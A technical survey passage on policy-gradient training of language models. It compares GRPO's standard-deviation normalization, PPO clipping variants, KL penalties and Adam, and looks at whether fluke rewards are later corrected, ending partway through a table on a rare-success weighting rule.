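Researchers disagree about whether GRPO should divide by the standard deviation σ. Questions on which nearly all responses fail, or nearly all succeed, have a small σ, so dividing by it gives them more weight than questions of medium difficulty. Liu and colleagues call this a "question-level difficulty bias". They derive the policy gradient for expected reward and conclude that σ doesn't belong in it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that dividing by a small σ can make gradients unstable.

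The derivation is correct when the objective is the average success rate. Subtracting the average reward of the other responses keeps the average update pointing along the gradient of the success rate, and subtracting the group mean gives the same advantages up to a constant factor of (G − 1)/G. Dividing by σ changes the direction of the average update because σ depends on the question.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, ask instead which objective the divided update does follow. For a question with success rate p, a large group's σ is close to √(p(1 − p)). GRPO's average update is then the gradient of p divided by √(p(1 − p)). Since 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, the update climbs that function of the success rate:

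gradient of p ÷ √(p(1 − p)) = gradient of 2 arcsin √p

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) reach the same result in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* and point out that the update is a biased estimate of the gradient of p itself. So GRPO is biased if the goal is the average success rate, but in large groups it is nearly unbiased if the goal is the average of 2 arcsin √p.

Both functions rise whenever the success rate rises, so for a single question the choice affects only the speed of learning. When many questions share one network, the choice also affects how much each question influences the parameters. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%, so an improvement of one percentage point counts about five times as much on the harder question, whereas both improvements would count equally if the objective were the success rate itself.

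This preference is much milder with groups of ordinary size. Davis and Recht show that the average update still follows an increasing function of the success rate at any finite group size. By their formula, the slope of this function at a success rate of zero is √(G − 1), the advantage of a lone success, whereas the slope of the arcsine function grows without limit. With groups of 8, the slope is about 2.6 at a 1% success rate and 1.9 at 50%, so a question with a 1% success rate counts only about 1.4 times as much as one with a 50% success rate. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question with a 5% success rate needs groups of 69 before the average push reaches 95% of its large-group value. With groups of 8, it reaches 54%.

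There is little evidence about which objective works better. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that Dr. GRPO kept reasoning performance about the same while making wrong answers much shorter. But Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length, and they attribute the shorter answers to that change, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by σ.

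Bay and Yearick tested the effect of the division alone in a simulation of 6,000 questions, each with its own logit and a starting difficulty drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of 8, the hardest quarter of the questions averaged a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that difference may come from faster learning, since σ is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every step at a given learning rate. The simulated questions also shared no parameters, so they couldn't compete with one another as they would in a real model. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling over the plain success rate, and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

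*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that rare successes on hard questions get too little weight, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. Its main results cover only advantages that are not divided by σ, and only groups that contain both successes and failures. If a question's true success rate is p, the exact advantage of a correct response is 1 − p. The group can only estimate p from its own responses, and a mixed group always contains at least one success. For questions with success rates below 50%, the group mean therefore overestimates p on average, and correct responses get too small an advantage. For questions above 50%, wrong responses get too small a penalty. When p is below 1/G, every mixed group overestimates it, because the group mean is at least 1/G.

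In the running example the exact advantage is 0.99, and a lone success gets 0.875 in a group of 8 and 0.984 in a group of 64. Yang, Chen and colleagues state that this modest shortfall disappears in the average over all groups, because groups in which every attempt fails, which the analysis excludes, underestimate p. Their method, which uses past results to give hard questions more weight, improved several GRPO-style algorithms on mathematics benchmarks. Those gains could come from correcting the estimate or simply from favoring hard questions, as the arcsine objective also does.

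They also prove that dividing by σ does not remove the error. The exact normalized advantage is the value an infinitely large group would give, √((1 − p)/p), which is 9.95 when the rare action has a probability of 1%. A lone success in a group of 8 gets 2.65. Liu and colleagues consider this too high because it is almost three times the correct weight for maximizing the plain success rate. Yang, Chen and colleagues consider it too low because it is about a quarter of the large-group value.

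## How do ratio clipping and other limits restrain a rare action's gain?

The advantage determines how strongly one gradient step pushes the policy. But generating responses takes a lot of compute, so many training programs take several gradient steps on each batch, and a single lucky success can push the policy several times. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and GRPO both restrain this by checking how far the action's probability has moved since the agent sampled it.

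### PPO's clipped objective

PPO tracks the movement with the probability ratio r, which is the action's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the agent sampled it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the objective for one sample as:

objective = min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. A common value for ε is 0.2. The program adjusts the parameters to raise the average of this objective over the batch.

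When the advantage is positive, the formula reduces to A × min(r, 1 + ε), and its gradient depends on the ratio:

- At the first gradient step the policy hasn't changed since sampling, so r is exactly 1. The gradient is A times the gradient of the log-probability, which is the ordinary REINFORCE update. Clipping has no effect.
- While r is below 1 + ε, the gradient is A × r times the gradient of the log-probability, so each push is slightly stronger than the last.
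- Once r exceeds 1 + ε, the objective is flat. The gradient is zero, and the sample no longer contributes to the update.

When the advantage is negative, the clipped objective is flat for ratios below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, a sampled failure therefore no longer lowers the action's probability once that probability has fallen by a fifth. The limit applies only in the direction that improves the objective. If other samples have lowered a rewarded action's ratio to 0.7, the success still pushes it back up, but the factor r reduces the push to 70% of its original strength.

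A flat objective gives no gradient to pull the ratio back. If one step carries the ratio to 1.5, this sample does nothing to return it to 1.2, and updates from other samples can carry it further. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm*, Zhu and Rosendo (2020) attribute some of PPO's instability to the sudden flattening and propose a smoother curve. They compare it with an earlier "rollback" variant, in which the objective slopes downward past the limit.

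Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without a limit, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than a random one. Many language-model programs adopted 0.2 as their default, but these tests used small networks to control simulated bodies, so the best value of ε may not carry over to language models.

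### Several steps on one success

In the running example, one step on the rare action's success raises its ratio to 1.216. This is past a limit of 1.2, so further steps on the same success change nothing. The table compares this with two calculated alternatives, one that keeps the ratio in the objective but removes the limit, and one that repeats the REINFORCE step.

| Steps on the same success | PPO, limit 1.2 | Ratio without a limit | Repeated REINFORCE step |
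|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22% | 1.22% | 1.22% |
| 2 | 1.22% | 1.54% | 1.48% |
| 3 | 1.22% | 2.08% | 1.79% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 1.22% | 65% | 3.8% |

Without a limit, seven steps on one success would make the rare action the usual choice. The growth accelerates because the ratio multiplies the gradient. After six steps the ratio is 14, so the seventh step is about 14 times as strong as a step taken at a ratio of 1. The ratio can grow this large only for an action that started out rare, since an action that began at 50% can never have a ratio above 2.

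PPO compares the ratio with the limit before each step, so the limit doesn't restrict the size of the first step. With an unnormalized advantage of about 23, the rare action's probability would still jump from 1% to 50% in one step. Its ratio would then be 50, and the clipped objective would only prevent that success from raising the probability further.

The limit also has little effect when a program uses each response only once, unless earlier steps have already changed the policy. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 responses to each of 512 questions and split the resulting 8,192 responses into 16 smaller batches, with one gradient step on each. In the first batch, every token has a ratio of 1. By the last batch, fifteen steps have changed the policy, so some tokens may already be past the limit, and clipping then discards the only push they would have had.

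Averaging over a batch further reduces how much each step changes the rare action's ratio. If its success is one of 100 samples, the first step raises the ratio only to 1.002, and reaching the clipping limit of 1.2 would take about 85 steps on that batch. By this calculation, clipping should almost never affect a lone success. But training runs do clip rare tokens, probably because many samples push shared parameters in the same direction and because the usual optimizer enlarges small gradients.

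### Why a fixed ratio stops rare actions first

Limiting the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one limits its relative gain. With ε = 0.2, an action with a probability of 1% may rise to 1.2% in one round of sampling and updating, and a 50% action may rise to 60%. The upper limit has no effect on actions that start above about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2), because it would exceed 100%. For a 90% action, it would be 108%.

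Rare actions also reach the limit in fewer steps, because the same reward gives them a larger relative gain. A 50% action's ratio rises only to 1.05 after one step and passes the limit on the fifth, when the action's probability has reached 62%. The action has then gained 12 percentage points from one success, compared with 0.2 for the rare action.

Most tokens that a trained language model generates are too probable for the upper limit to matter. In *DCPO*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that after about 60 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, some 95% of the tokens it generated had a probability above 90%. The upper limit therefore affects a small minority of tokens, mostly those where the model could have chosen a different token. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that clipping removed from the updates of a 3-billion-parameter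 model. About a fifth of these were tokens with a probability below 20% that had hit the upper limit, and during the first 50 steps the share was about 60%.

If the rare action's probability rises exactly to the clipping limit in every round, it grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. Going from 1% to 50% then takes 22 rounds, and the agent has to sample the action in each of them. A limit of 1.28 reduces this to 16 rounds. A single very large reward can't shorten the process if each gradient step is small enough for clipping to stop the ratio near 1.2.

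The limits restrict a whole response less than a single token, because they apply to each token separately and the allowed increases multiply. With a limit of 1.2 per token, a response that depends on ten unusual tokens can become 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, times as likely in one round. With a limit of 1.28, it can become almost 12 times as likely. The probability of an unusual line of reasoning can therefore grow much faster if the reasoning is spread over many mildly surprising tokens than if it depends on a single very surprising one.

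Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), another relative of GRPO, applies the limit to the whole response, using the geometric mean of its token ratios. Yang, Dou and colleagues ran it with an upper limit of 1.0004, which lets the probability of a 1,000-token response rise by about 49%. If the other tokens' probabilities stayed the same, one rare token's probability could rise by the full 49%, compared with 20% under PPO. In a 100-token response, it could rise by only 4%. Once the mean passes the limit, GSPO drops the whole response. In the runs by Yang, Dou and colleagues, this excluded more than 11% of tokens with one model and more than 15% with another, far more than the token-level methods did.

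### Raising the upper limit

Yu and colleagues argued that the fixed limit was making their model too predictable. In their first runs with GRPO, the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are, fell quickly. Entropy is high when many tokens share the probability and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. Practitioners call a rapid fall entropy collapse, and it is harmful because the responses in each group become nearly identical, so the model learns little from them. The tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 20%, which is consistent with clipping holding back the less likely choices.

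DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because widening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down to zero. With Clip-Higher, entropy stayed higher and the responses were more varied.

The change had a small effect on accuracy. On AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 problems, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 36% to 38%, an average gain of 0.6 of a problem. Together, all the DAPO changes raised the score from 30% to 50%. The largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong.

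In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retested popular techniques one at a time in a common framework. They conclude that Clip-Higher promotes useful exploration in aligned models, which have already been post-trained to follow instructions. A small model's performance appeared to keep improving as they raised the upper limit.

In other reports, the higher limit only postpones collapse. Verma's (2026) practitioner's book, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes several attempts to train a 4-billion-parameter search agent. In the first, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. With Clip-Higher, entropy held up for a few hundred steps and then declined in the same way. Verma's explanation is that the higher limit gives good rare tokens more room to gain probability, but every success still concentrates probability on whatever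 the model already does. Li, Wang and colleagues relay a similar finding from earlier research, in which performance often broke down after the initial gains.

In their own 3-billion-parameter runs, however, Clip-Higher avoided the early collapse that occurred with ordinary GRPO. Yang, Dou and colleagues found that entropy under DAPO tended to rise on their larger models, though it fluctuated widely. These runs lasted 800 and 400 steps and used mathematics problems that need no outside tools, whereas Verma's agent had to run searches over several turns. A higher limit therefore slows the loss of rare alternatives, but whether it slows it enough seems to depend on the task and the length of the run.

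Restraining updates to confident tokens eventually worked for Verma. The method, Clip-Cov, finds the tokens that most strongly combine high probability with high advantage and withholds the update from the top 0.02% of them. Together with the raised limit, this kept entropy from collapsing or exploding over 750 steps. This is one person's experience with one agent, but it makes sense because under softmax, the other tokens lose whatever probability the common tokens gain.

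### Limits that depend on probability

No fixed ratio limit suits both low-probability and high-probability tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 8%, which can gain only 1.6 percentage points under a limit of 1.2. Letting it gain 40 points would require a limit of about 6, which would have no effect on a token at 80%, since that token's probability can rise by a factor of at most 1.25. Two methods therefore compute a separate limit for each token from its probability at sampling.

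DCPO, the method of Yang, Dou and colleagues, starts from the noise that the ratio adds to the gradient estimate. Its contribution depends on the ratio and on the token's new probability, so they cap the product of the two: (r − 1) × new probability may not exceed a constant, 0.2 for increases. The new probability is r times the old one, which turns the condition into a quadratic equation with the solution:

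highest ratio = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(1 + 0.8 ÷ old probability)

For an action with a probability of 1%, the formula limits the probability ratio to 0.5 + 0.5 × √81 = 5. For tokens with a probability below about 0.2%, the limit is fixed at 10 because the formula would otherwise allow extreme ratios.

In BandPO, Li, Wang and colleagues set a budget for how much the whole distribution may change. They measure change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They recommend a budget of 0.05. A token's upper limit is the probability it would reach if it used the entire budget while all other tokens' probabilities shrank in proportion. The table gives the resulting limits, with BandPO's divergence calculated from the old policy to the new one.

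| Rule | Limit for a 1% action | Limit for a 50% action | Limit for a 90% action | Rounds from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.2% | 60% | none | 22 |
| Clip-Higher, 0.28 | 1.28% | 64% | none | 16 |
| DCPO | 5.0% | 65% | none | 5 |
| BandPO, budget 0.05 | 7.8% | 65% | 96.9% | 5 |

The rules set similar limits for an action at 50% probability but very different limits for one at 1%. The last column assumes that training reaches the limit in every round. A higher limit allows a larger gain but doesn't cause one, and the gain from a lone success with a small weight in the batch would be too small for the higher limit to matter.

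On the 7-billion-parameter model, DCPO averaged 38.8% on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem, against 32.1% for GRPO and 31.6% for DAPO. Averaged over three competition benchmarks, however, DCPO and DAPO were almost level with a 14-billion-parameter model (39.0% and 38.9%), and DAPO scored slightly higher with a 3-billion-parameter one (23.1% against 22.7%). DCPO also changes how the program standardizes advantages and averages over tokens, so these scores don't isolate the effect of its new limit. When Yang, Dou and colleagues tested the limit alone on the 7-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO, DAPO and GSPO.

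BandPO changes only the limit, which makes its results easier to interpret. The table shows average accuracy on three competition benchmarks. "Relaxed" BandPO keeps the wide limits for rare tokens but loosens those for common tokens to match Clip-Higher.

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Relaxed BandPO | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 37.4% | 39.5% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 17.6% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
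| Qwen 7B | 49.0% | 48.4% | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| Llama 8B | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 47.4% |

The difference between Clip-Higher and the relaxed version is a rough measure of the benefit of loosening the limit on rare tokens. It was zero for the two smaller models and 2.2 and 0.6 points for the larger ones. Tightening the limit on common tokens then added between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Li, Wang and colleagues present BandPO as a way to loosen the limit on rare actions, but in these results tightening it on common ones contributed about as much. The full method almost eliminated upper-limit clipping of rare tokens, while clipping as many tokens overall as ordinary GRPO. Its final entropy was about 0.2 instead of 0.02.

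### Removing the limit for successes

In *UP*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove the upper limit, but only for samples with a positive advantage. They first tried setting DAPO's upper limit to infinity. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model this way looked normal for 80 steps, and then the length of the gradient rose to about 10¹³. The same mechanism appears on a small scale in the running example, where the ratio multiplies each push until the rare action's probability jumps from 14% to 65% in one step.

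Their method, UP, therefore removes the ratio as well as the limit. It divides the action's probability by its current value instead of its value at sampling, and treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. The result is the REINFORCE update, repeated at each step without amplification, as in the last column of the earlier table. After seven steps, the rare action's probability reaches 3.8%, three times what PPO allows but still far from dominant. UP keeps the usual clipping for failures. When Fan, Liu and colleagues removed it for failures too, training broke down within 25 steps.

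UP peaked at 51.2% on AIME 2024, against 47.7% for DAPO, and its entropy stayed higher. Comparing peaks favors the method whose scores fluctuate more, so the size of this gap is uncertain. In a broader test of an 8-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks, the GRPO version of UP averaged 61.3%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO and 60.2% for GSPO, the best of the eleven alternatives. UP was stable without an upper limit on successes, so the danger that PPO's limit is meant to prevent seems to come largely from the ratio in PPO's objective rather than from reinforcing rare successes.

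### Penalties for changing the policy

Some programs subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, either alongside clipping or instead of it. Schulman and colleagues penalized the divergence between the policy that sampled the data and the updated policy. After each round, the program doubled the penalty's weight if the divergence was more than 1.5 times its target and halved the weight if it was less than two thirds of the target. With the best target, this method scored 0.74 on the robotics tasks, compared with 0.82 for clipping.

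A penalty of this kind barely restrains a rare action, whereas PPO's clipping is strictest for rare actions. Raising the running example's action from 1% to 1.22% produces a divergence of 0.0002, compared with 0.0012 when the same reward goes to an action that starts at 50%. The program then averages the divergence over the situations in the batch. If a rare action rose from 1% to 50% in one situation out of a thousand and nothing else changed, the average would be 0.0006, far below the best target of 0.01.

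The penalty in GRPO measures the policy's distance from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. At the start the two are identical and the penalty is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't weaken the first update. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and unlike clipping, it pulls the policy back.

If the objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference, the penalty and the reward balance once the gap between the two logits has moved by the difference in reward divided by β, which is 1/β in the running example. With β = 0.5 the gap moves by 2 and the rare action settles at 6.9%, however often the agent samples it. With β = 0.1 the gap moves by 10 and the action settles at 99.6%. A strong penalty can therefore permanently cap a rare action's probability, though a larger reward raises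 the cap. A weak penalty hardly matters for an action that reliably earns more.

Yu and colleagues left this penalty out of DAPO because they thought a model must move far from its starting point to learn to produce long chains of reasoning. DCPO also omits it, so neither method's objective has a term that pulls the policy back toward its initial behavior.

### Gradient-norm clipping and Adam

The remaining limits act on the parameters, regardless of the probabilities. Gradient-norm clipping scales the whole gradient down to a threshold length if it is longer, without changing its direction. With a threshold of 1, the running example's first success would raise the rare action's probability to 1.15% instead of 1.22%, and a reward of 1,000 would also raise it to 1.15%. Unlike PPO's limit, this one applies to the first step. If one sample's gradient is 100 times as long as all the others in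 the batch combined, the rescaling also cuts the others to about a hundredth of their normal influence, so the model learns almost nothing from them.

The calculations so far have assumed that a parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. In practice most programs use Adam, which Schulman and colleagues recommend for PPO, or its close relative AdamW, which Yu and colleagues used with a learning rate of one millionth. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It moves the parameter by:

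learning rate × average gradient ÷ √(average squared gradient)

With Adam's usual settings, a new gradient g enters the average of gradients with a weight of 0.1, and its square enters the average of squared gradients with a weight of 0.001. Suppose training has run for a long time and a parameter has had no gradient recently, so both averages are near zero. When a rare success produces g, the parameter moves by 0.1g ÷ √(0.001g²), which is about 3.2 learning rates. The size of g cancels out, so the parameter moves equally far whether the reward was 1 or 1,000.

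The parameter also keeps moving afterwards, even if no further gradient arrives. The average gradient shrinks by 10% per step while the average of the squares hardly changes, so the later steps add up to about nine times the first. In total, the one event moves the parameter by about 32 learning rates, which is 0.00003 if the learning rate is one millionth.

Adam therefore caps the effect of a huge reward but can enlarge the effect of a small one. A success that makes up 1/512 of a batch has a gradient 512 times smaller than it would have alone, but a parameter that only this success affects moves as far as it would if the success were the whole batch. The exception is an extremely small gradient, because Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator. Batch size fully dilutes the success's effect only on parameters that other samples also affect.

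In a language model, most parameters get some gradient from every batch. If a parameter's gradients are usually similar in size but vary in direction, a single gradient ten times that size moves it by about the learning rate, and one a hundred times that size moves it by about three times the learning rate. The large gradient then stays in the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, where it takes roughly 700 steps to lose half its weight. After the hundredfold gradient, the parameter at first moves only about a third as much as normal in response to ordinary gradients, so updates that might reverse the change also have less effect.

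## If the high reward was a fluke, does later training undo the gain?

A gain in probability makes the agent try the action again sooner. If the first reward was a fluke, later rewards will tend to be lower, and the resulting updates can reduce the action's probability again. With the ordinary softmax policy gradient, this correction usually works, although it can take a long time. Some faster update rules change the policy so much after a single sample that the correction may never happen.

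### How retesting corrects a fluke

In the running example, a fluke reward of 1 raises the rare action's probability from 1% to 1.22%, which shortens the average wait for its next draw from 100 draws to 82. If the action earns −1 on that draw, the gap between the two logits widens by 0.198, and the probability returns to almost exactly 1%.

An action that is only slightly worse than the usual one takes longer to correct. If its advantage is −0.1 on every later visit, its probability takes about ten visits and 900 draws to return to 1%. If the advantage is −0.01, it takes about 100 visits and 9,000 draws. But the slow corrections also lose little reward. Compared with an agent whose probability stayed at 1%, the agent loses about 0.2 of reward in total from the extra visits when the advantage is −1 and about 0.1 when it is −0.1.

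The correction depends on later rewards falling below the baseline. Suppose a grader passes a wrong answer once and rejects it every time after that. If the model's other answers to the question are also wrong, the baseline is close to 0, so each later rejection has an advantage close to 0 and hardly changes the answer's probability. The wrong answer keeps its gain until the model samples a correct one. Reinforcing the correct answer takes probability from all the others, and its reward raises the baseline, so further rejections have a clearly negative advantage and lower the wrong answer's probability.

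If rewards are noisy, a lucky streak can also make a bad action more likely. Suppose the rare action earns 1 in 45% of its trials and −1 in the other 55%, for an average of −0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the chance that its probability ever reaches 50% after the first fluke is below 1%, because it would need 27 more successes than failures. With a learning rate of 1, the first fluke raises the action's probability to 6.8%, and two more successes in a row, which have a 20% chance, raise it to 65%.

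Bad luck is harder to correct than good luck, because an agent that learns only from its own actions gets evidence more slowly about an action it underrates than about one it overrates. If a good rare action fails on its first trial, with an advantage of −1, its probability drops from 1% to 0.82% and the average wait for the next trial grows from 100 draws to 122. After five failures in a row the wait is 268 draws, compared with 38 after five successes. This asymmetry is called the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

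### When one draw settles the matter

The natural policy gradient makes both kinds of luck far more consequential. For a softmax policy, it changes the sampled action's logit by:

learning rate × advantage ÷ probability of the sampled action

The other logits do not change. In the running example, the rare action's logit rises by 0.1 × 1 ÷ 0.01 = 10, so a single success raises its probability from 1% to about 99.6%. Starting from the same 1%, a single failure with an advantage of −1 lowers the logit by 10 and reduces the probability to about one in 2.2 million.

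The division is useful because it cancels the factor P that slows the ordinary expected update for rare actions. On average, each logit then rises in proportion to its action's reward, however rare the action is. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that with exact gradients, the natural policy gradient approaches the best policy exponentially fast. With the ordinary softmax gradient, the shortfall in reward shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of updates.

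However, a training run learns from individual samples, and each sample's update includes the full correction for rarity. If the reward that raised the rare action's probability to 99.6% was a fluke, and the action earns −1 from then on, it takes about 48 failures to bring the probability back to 50%. With the ordinary update, one failure would have undone the much smaller gain. This is the favorable case, in which the later rewards fall below the baseline.

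### Committal behaviour

Later training may not undo the gain. If the baseline is lower than the reward of a poor action, every draw of that action raises its probability, so the agent draws it more often. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls this committal behaviour, where the update reinforces whatever the agent just did, regardless of its quality.

Their simplest test has two actions, one that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0, and a baseline of −1. Even the worse action then has an advantage of 1. They ran the natural policy gradient 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Since the rewards had no noise, these runs failed because they drew the worse action too often at the start, not because of a fluke reward.

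The running example has the same rewards as this test, but its better action starts at 1%, so a baseline of −1 would make it a harder version of the test. Each draw of the usual action would cut the rare action's probability by about a tenth, and by direct calculation, about 90% of runs would never draw the rare action.

Any baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this in the two-action problem, because every draw then moves the policy toward the better action. With three actions the choice is less obvious. Chung and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that gave the best action a probability of only 0.6% and the second-best 12%. They compared four baselines over fifteen runs each:

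- With the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, some runs ended at the second-best action.
- With a baseline 0.5 lower, runs committed quickly, and some again ended at the second-best action.
- With a baseline 0.5 higher, every run reached the best action.
- With the policy's current average reward as the baseline, every run also reached the best action, though convergence could be slow.

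The second and third baselines give updates with the same variance, so variance can't explain the difference. The minimum-variance baseline can lie below 0.7, and when it does, each draw of the second-best action reinforces that action. Chung and colleagues prove that in a problem of this kind the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong action with positive probability, while a baseline with larger variance leads to the right one with certainty. They also prove that the agent converges to the best policy, in probability, if something other than the current policy chooses the actions and gives each a large enough chance. Retesting an action then no longer depends on the policy's own mistakes.

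### The committal rate and its price

An agent can get stuck on an action forever if the action's probability approaches 100% fast enough when the agent draws only that action. Mei and colleagues call this speed the committal rate. Let q be the probability of drawing any other action. The chance that the agent never draws another action is the product of (1 − q) over all future draws. If q shrinks exponentially, its values add up to a finite total and the product is greater than zero, so the agent may repeat one action forever. If q shrinks only like 1/t, where t is the number of draws, the total is infinite and the product is zero, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually.

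The natural policy gradient can move the policy toward a single action exponentially fast. The ordinary softmax gradient can't, because it raises the sampled action's logit in proportion to (1 − P), which shrinks as the action becomes dominant. In the running example with a baseline of −1, 500 consecutive draws of the usual action would lower the rare action's probability only from 1% to 0.5% under the ordinary update. The chance of going 500 draws without the rare action is about 3%, and it falls toward zero as the number of draws grows. With the natural policy gradient, the chance of never drawing the rare action levels off at about 90%.

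Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that this contrast holds generally. With sampled updates, the ordinary softmax gradient converges to the best policy in probability, so the chance of any given shortfall shrinks to zero. The natural policy gradient has a positive chance of converging to any of the actions, including the worst. So does a third method, which divides each gradient by its length and therefore removes the braking effect of (1 − P). They also prove a trade-off for every algorithm that learns only from its own samples. If its shortfall shrinks faster than 1/t, it must fail to reach the best policy in some fraction of runs.

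These proofs don't directly apply to the methods that train language models. Mei and colleagues describe the natural policy gradient as the prototype for PPO, but PPO's first gradient step on fresh data is the ordinary REINFORCE update, which doesn't divide by the action's probability. Adam is a more plausible concern because it divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's gradients, which could weaken the braking effect much as dividing by the gradient's length does. This is a conjecture, since the analysis covers neither Adam nor clipping.

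### Noisy rewards and large steps

The 2021 results don't cover fluke rewards, because Mei and colleagues assume that the agent observes each action's reward without noise. The agent can still be lucky in which actions it samples. Mei and colleagues say it remains to be seen which of their conclusions hold when rewards are noisy.

Later work fills much of this gap. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove that the ordinary softmax update reaches the best policy with a constant step size, and that the shortfall shrinks like 1/t. (A bandit is a problem with a single situation, like the running example.) This works because the noise in the updates dies down whenever progress becomes slow, and because no action's probability can fall faster than 1/t. The agent therefore samples every action infinitely often, including a good action that was unlucky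 at first.

That proof needs a small step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) removes the condition. With noisy but bounded rewards, and no two actions with the same average, the ordinary update converges to the best action with probability one at any constant learning rate. The central step is a proof by contradiction that the agent can't end up drawing a single action forever:

1. Suppose it did. The other actions would then receive only finitely many direct updates, and their logits would stay within finite bounds.
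2. The repeated action's logit rises only in proportion to (1 − P), and under this assumption those amounts add up to a finite total. Its logit would stay bounded too.
3. With every logit bounded, every action keeps a probability above some fixed minimum, so the agent would draw all of them infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

With two actions, the agent therefore tries both infinitely often, and in the long run the difference between their average rewards outweighs the noise. So a fluke can't permanently mislead this kind of agent, however large the learning rate is.

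This guarantee is weak, though, because the theorem doesn't limit how long recovery can take. Researchers measure the effect of the delay by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm and shows that in some problems regret grows in proportion to time unless the learning rate is at most of the order of the squared gap between the best two actions, which is 0.01 for a gap of 0.1. A higher rate can be enough when all the inferior actions are equally bad. For those problems, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) cites an earlier result that regret grows only logarithmically with a rate of the order of the gap divided by the number of actions. In the small-scale calculation of lucky streaks above,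 a higher learning rate was also riskier, with the chance of takeover rising from below 1% at a rate of 0.1 to at least 20% at a rate of 1.

The natural policy gradient can also be made safe against noise, but it has to give up its speed. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) subtracts the policy's true average reward as the baseline. If rewards are exact, no update then ever lowers the policy's expected reward, and even a jump from 1% to 99.6% is an improvement, because the action really is better. With noisy rewards a lucky result on a bad action makes the policy worse, and the convergence proof requires a special learning rate:

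learning rate = P × |true average reward of the action − policy's average reward| ÷ (8 × squared reward range)

The factor P cancels the division by P in the update. With a reward range of 1, the running example's first success would then raise the rare action only to about 1.13%, slightly less than the ordinary update does. The formula also contains the action's true average reward, which an agent can't know from a single lucky result. The proof still helps explain why the baseline works. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the baseline must help in another way, which the analysis identifies as making the updates less aggressive.

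These results all assume that each action has its own logit. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee for arbitrary constant learning rates to policies whose logits are weighted sums of shared features, if the features meet certain conditions. A large neural network is much more complicated, and training on other situations can raise or lower a fluke action's probability before the agent tries it again.

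### A rule that favors rare successes

The ordinary update gives a rare failure the same weight as a rare success, so one failure can cancel one fluke. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, argues that this equal weighting is a mistake. The policy already avoids an action that is rare and bad, so lowering its probability further achieves little, while the large gradient adds noise to the batch. A rare success is more useful because it reveals a good action that the policy seldom takes.

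The proposed rule multiplies each sample's ordinary update by a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = sigmoid(advantage × surprisal)

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the action's probability, so rarer actions have higher surprisal. Osband calls the product of advantage and surprisal "delight". The sigmoid function turns large positive numbers into values close to 1, large negative numbers into values close to 0, and zero into 0.5. The table shows the weights for the two probabilities in the running example.

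| Sampled action | Surprisal | Weight if advantage is 1 | Weight if advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
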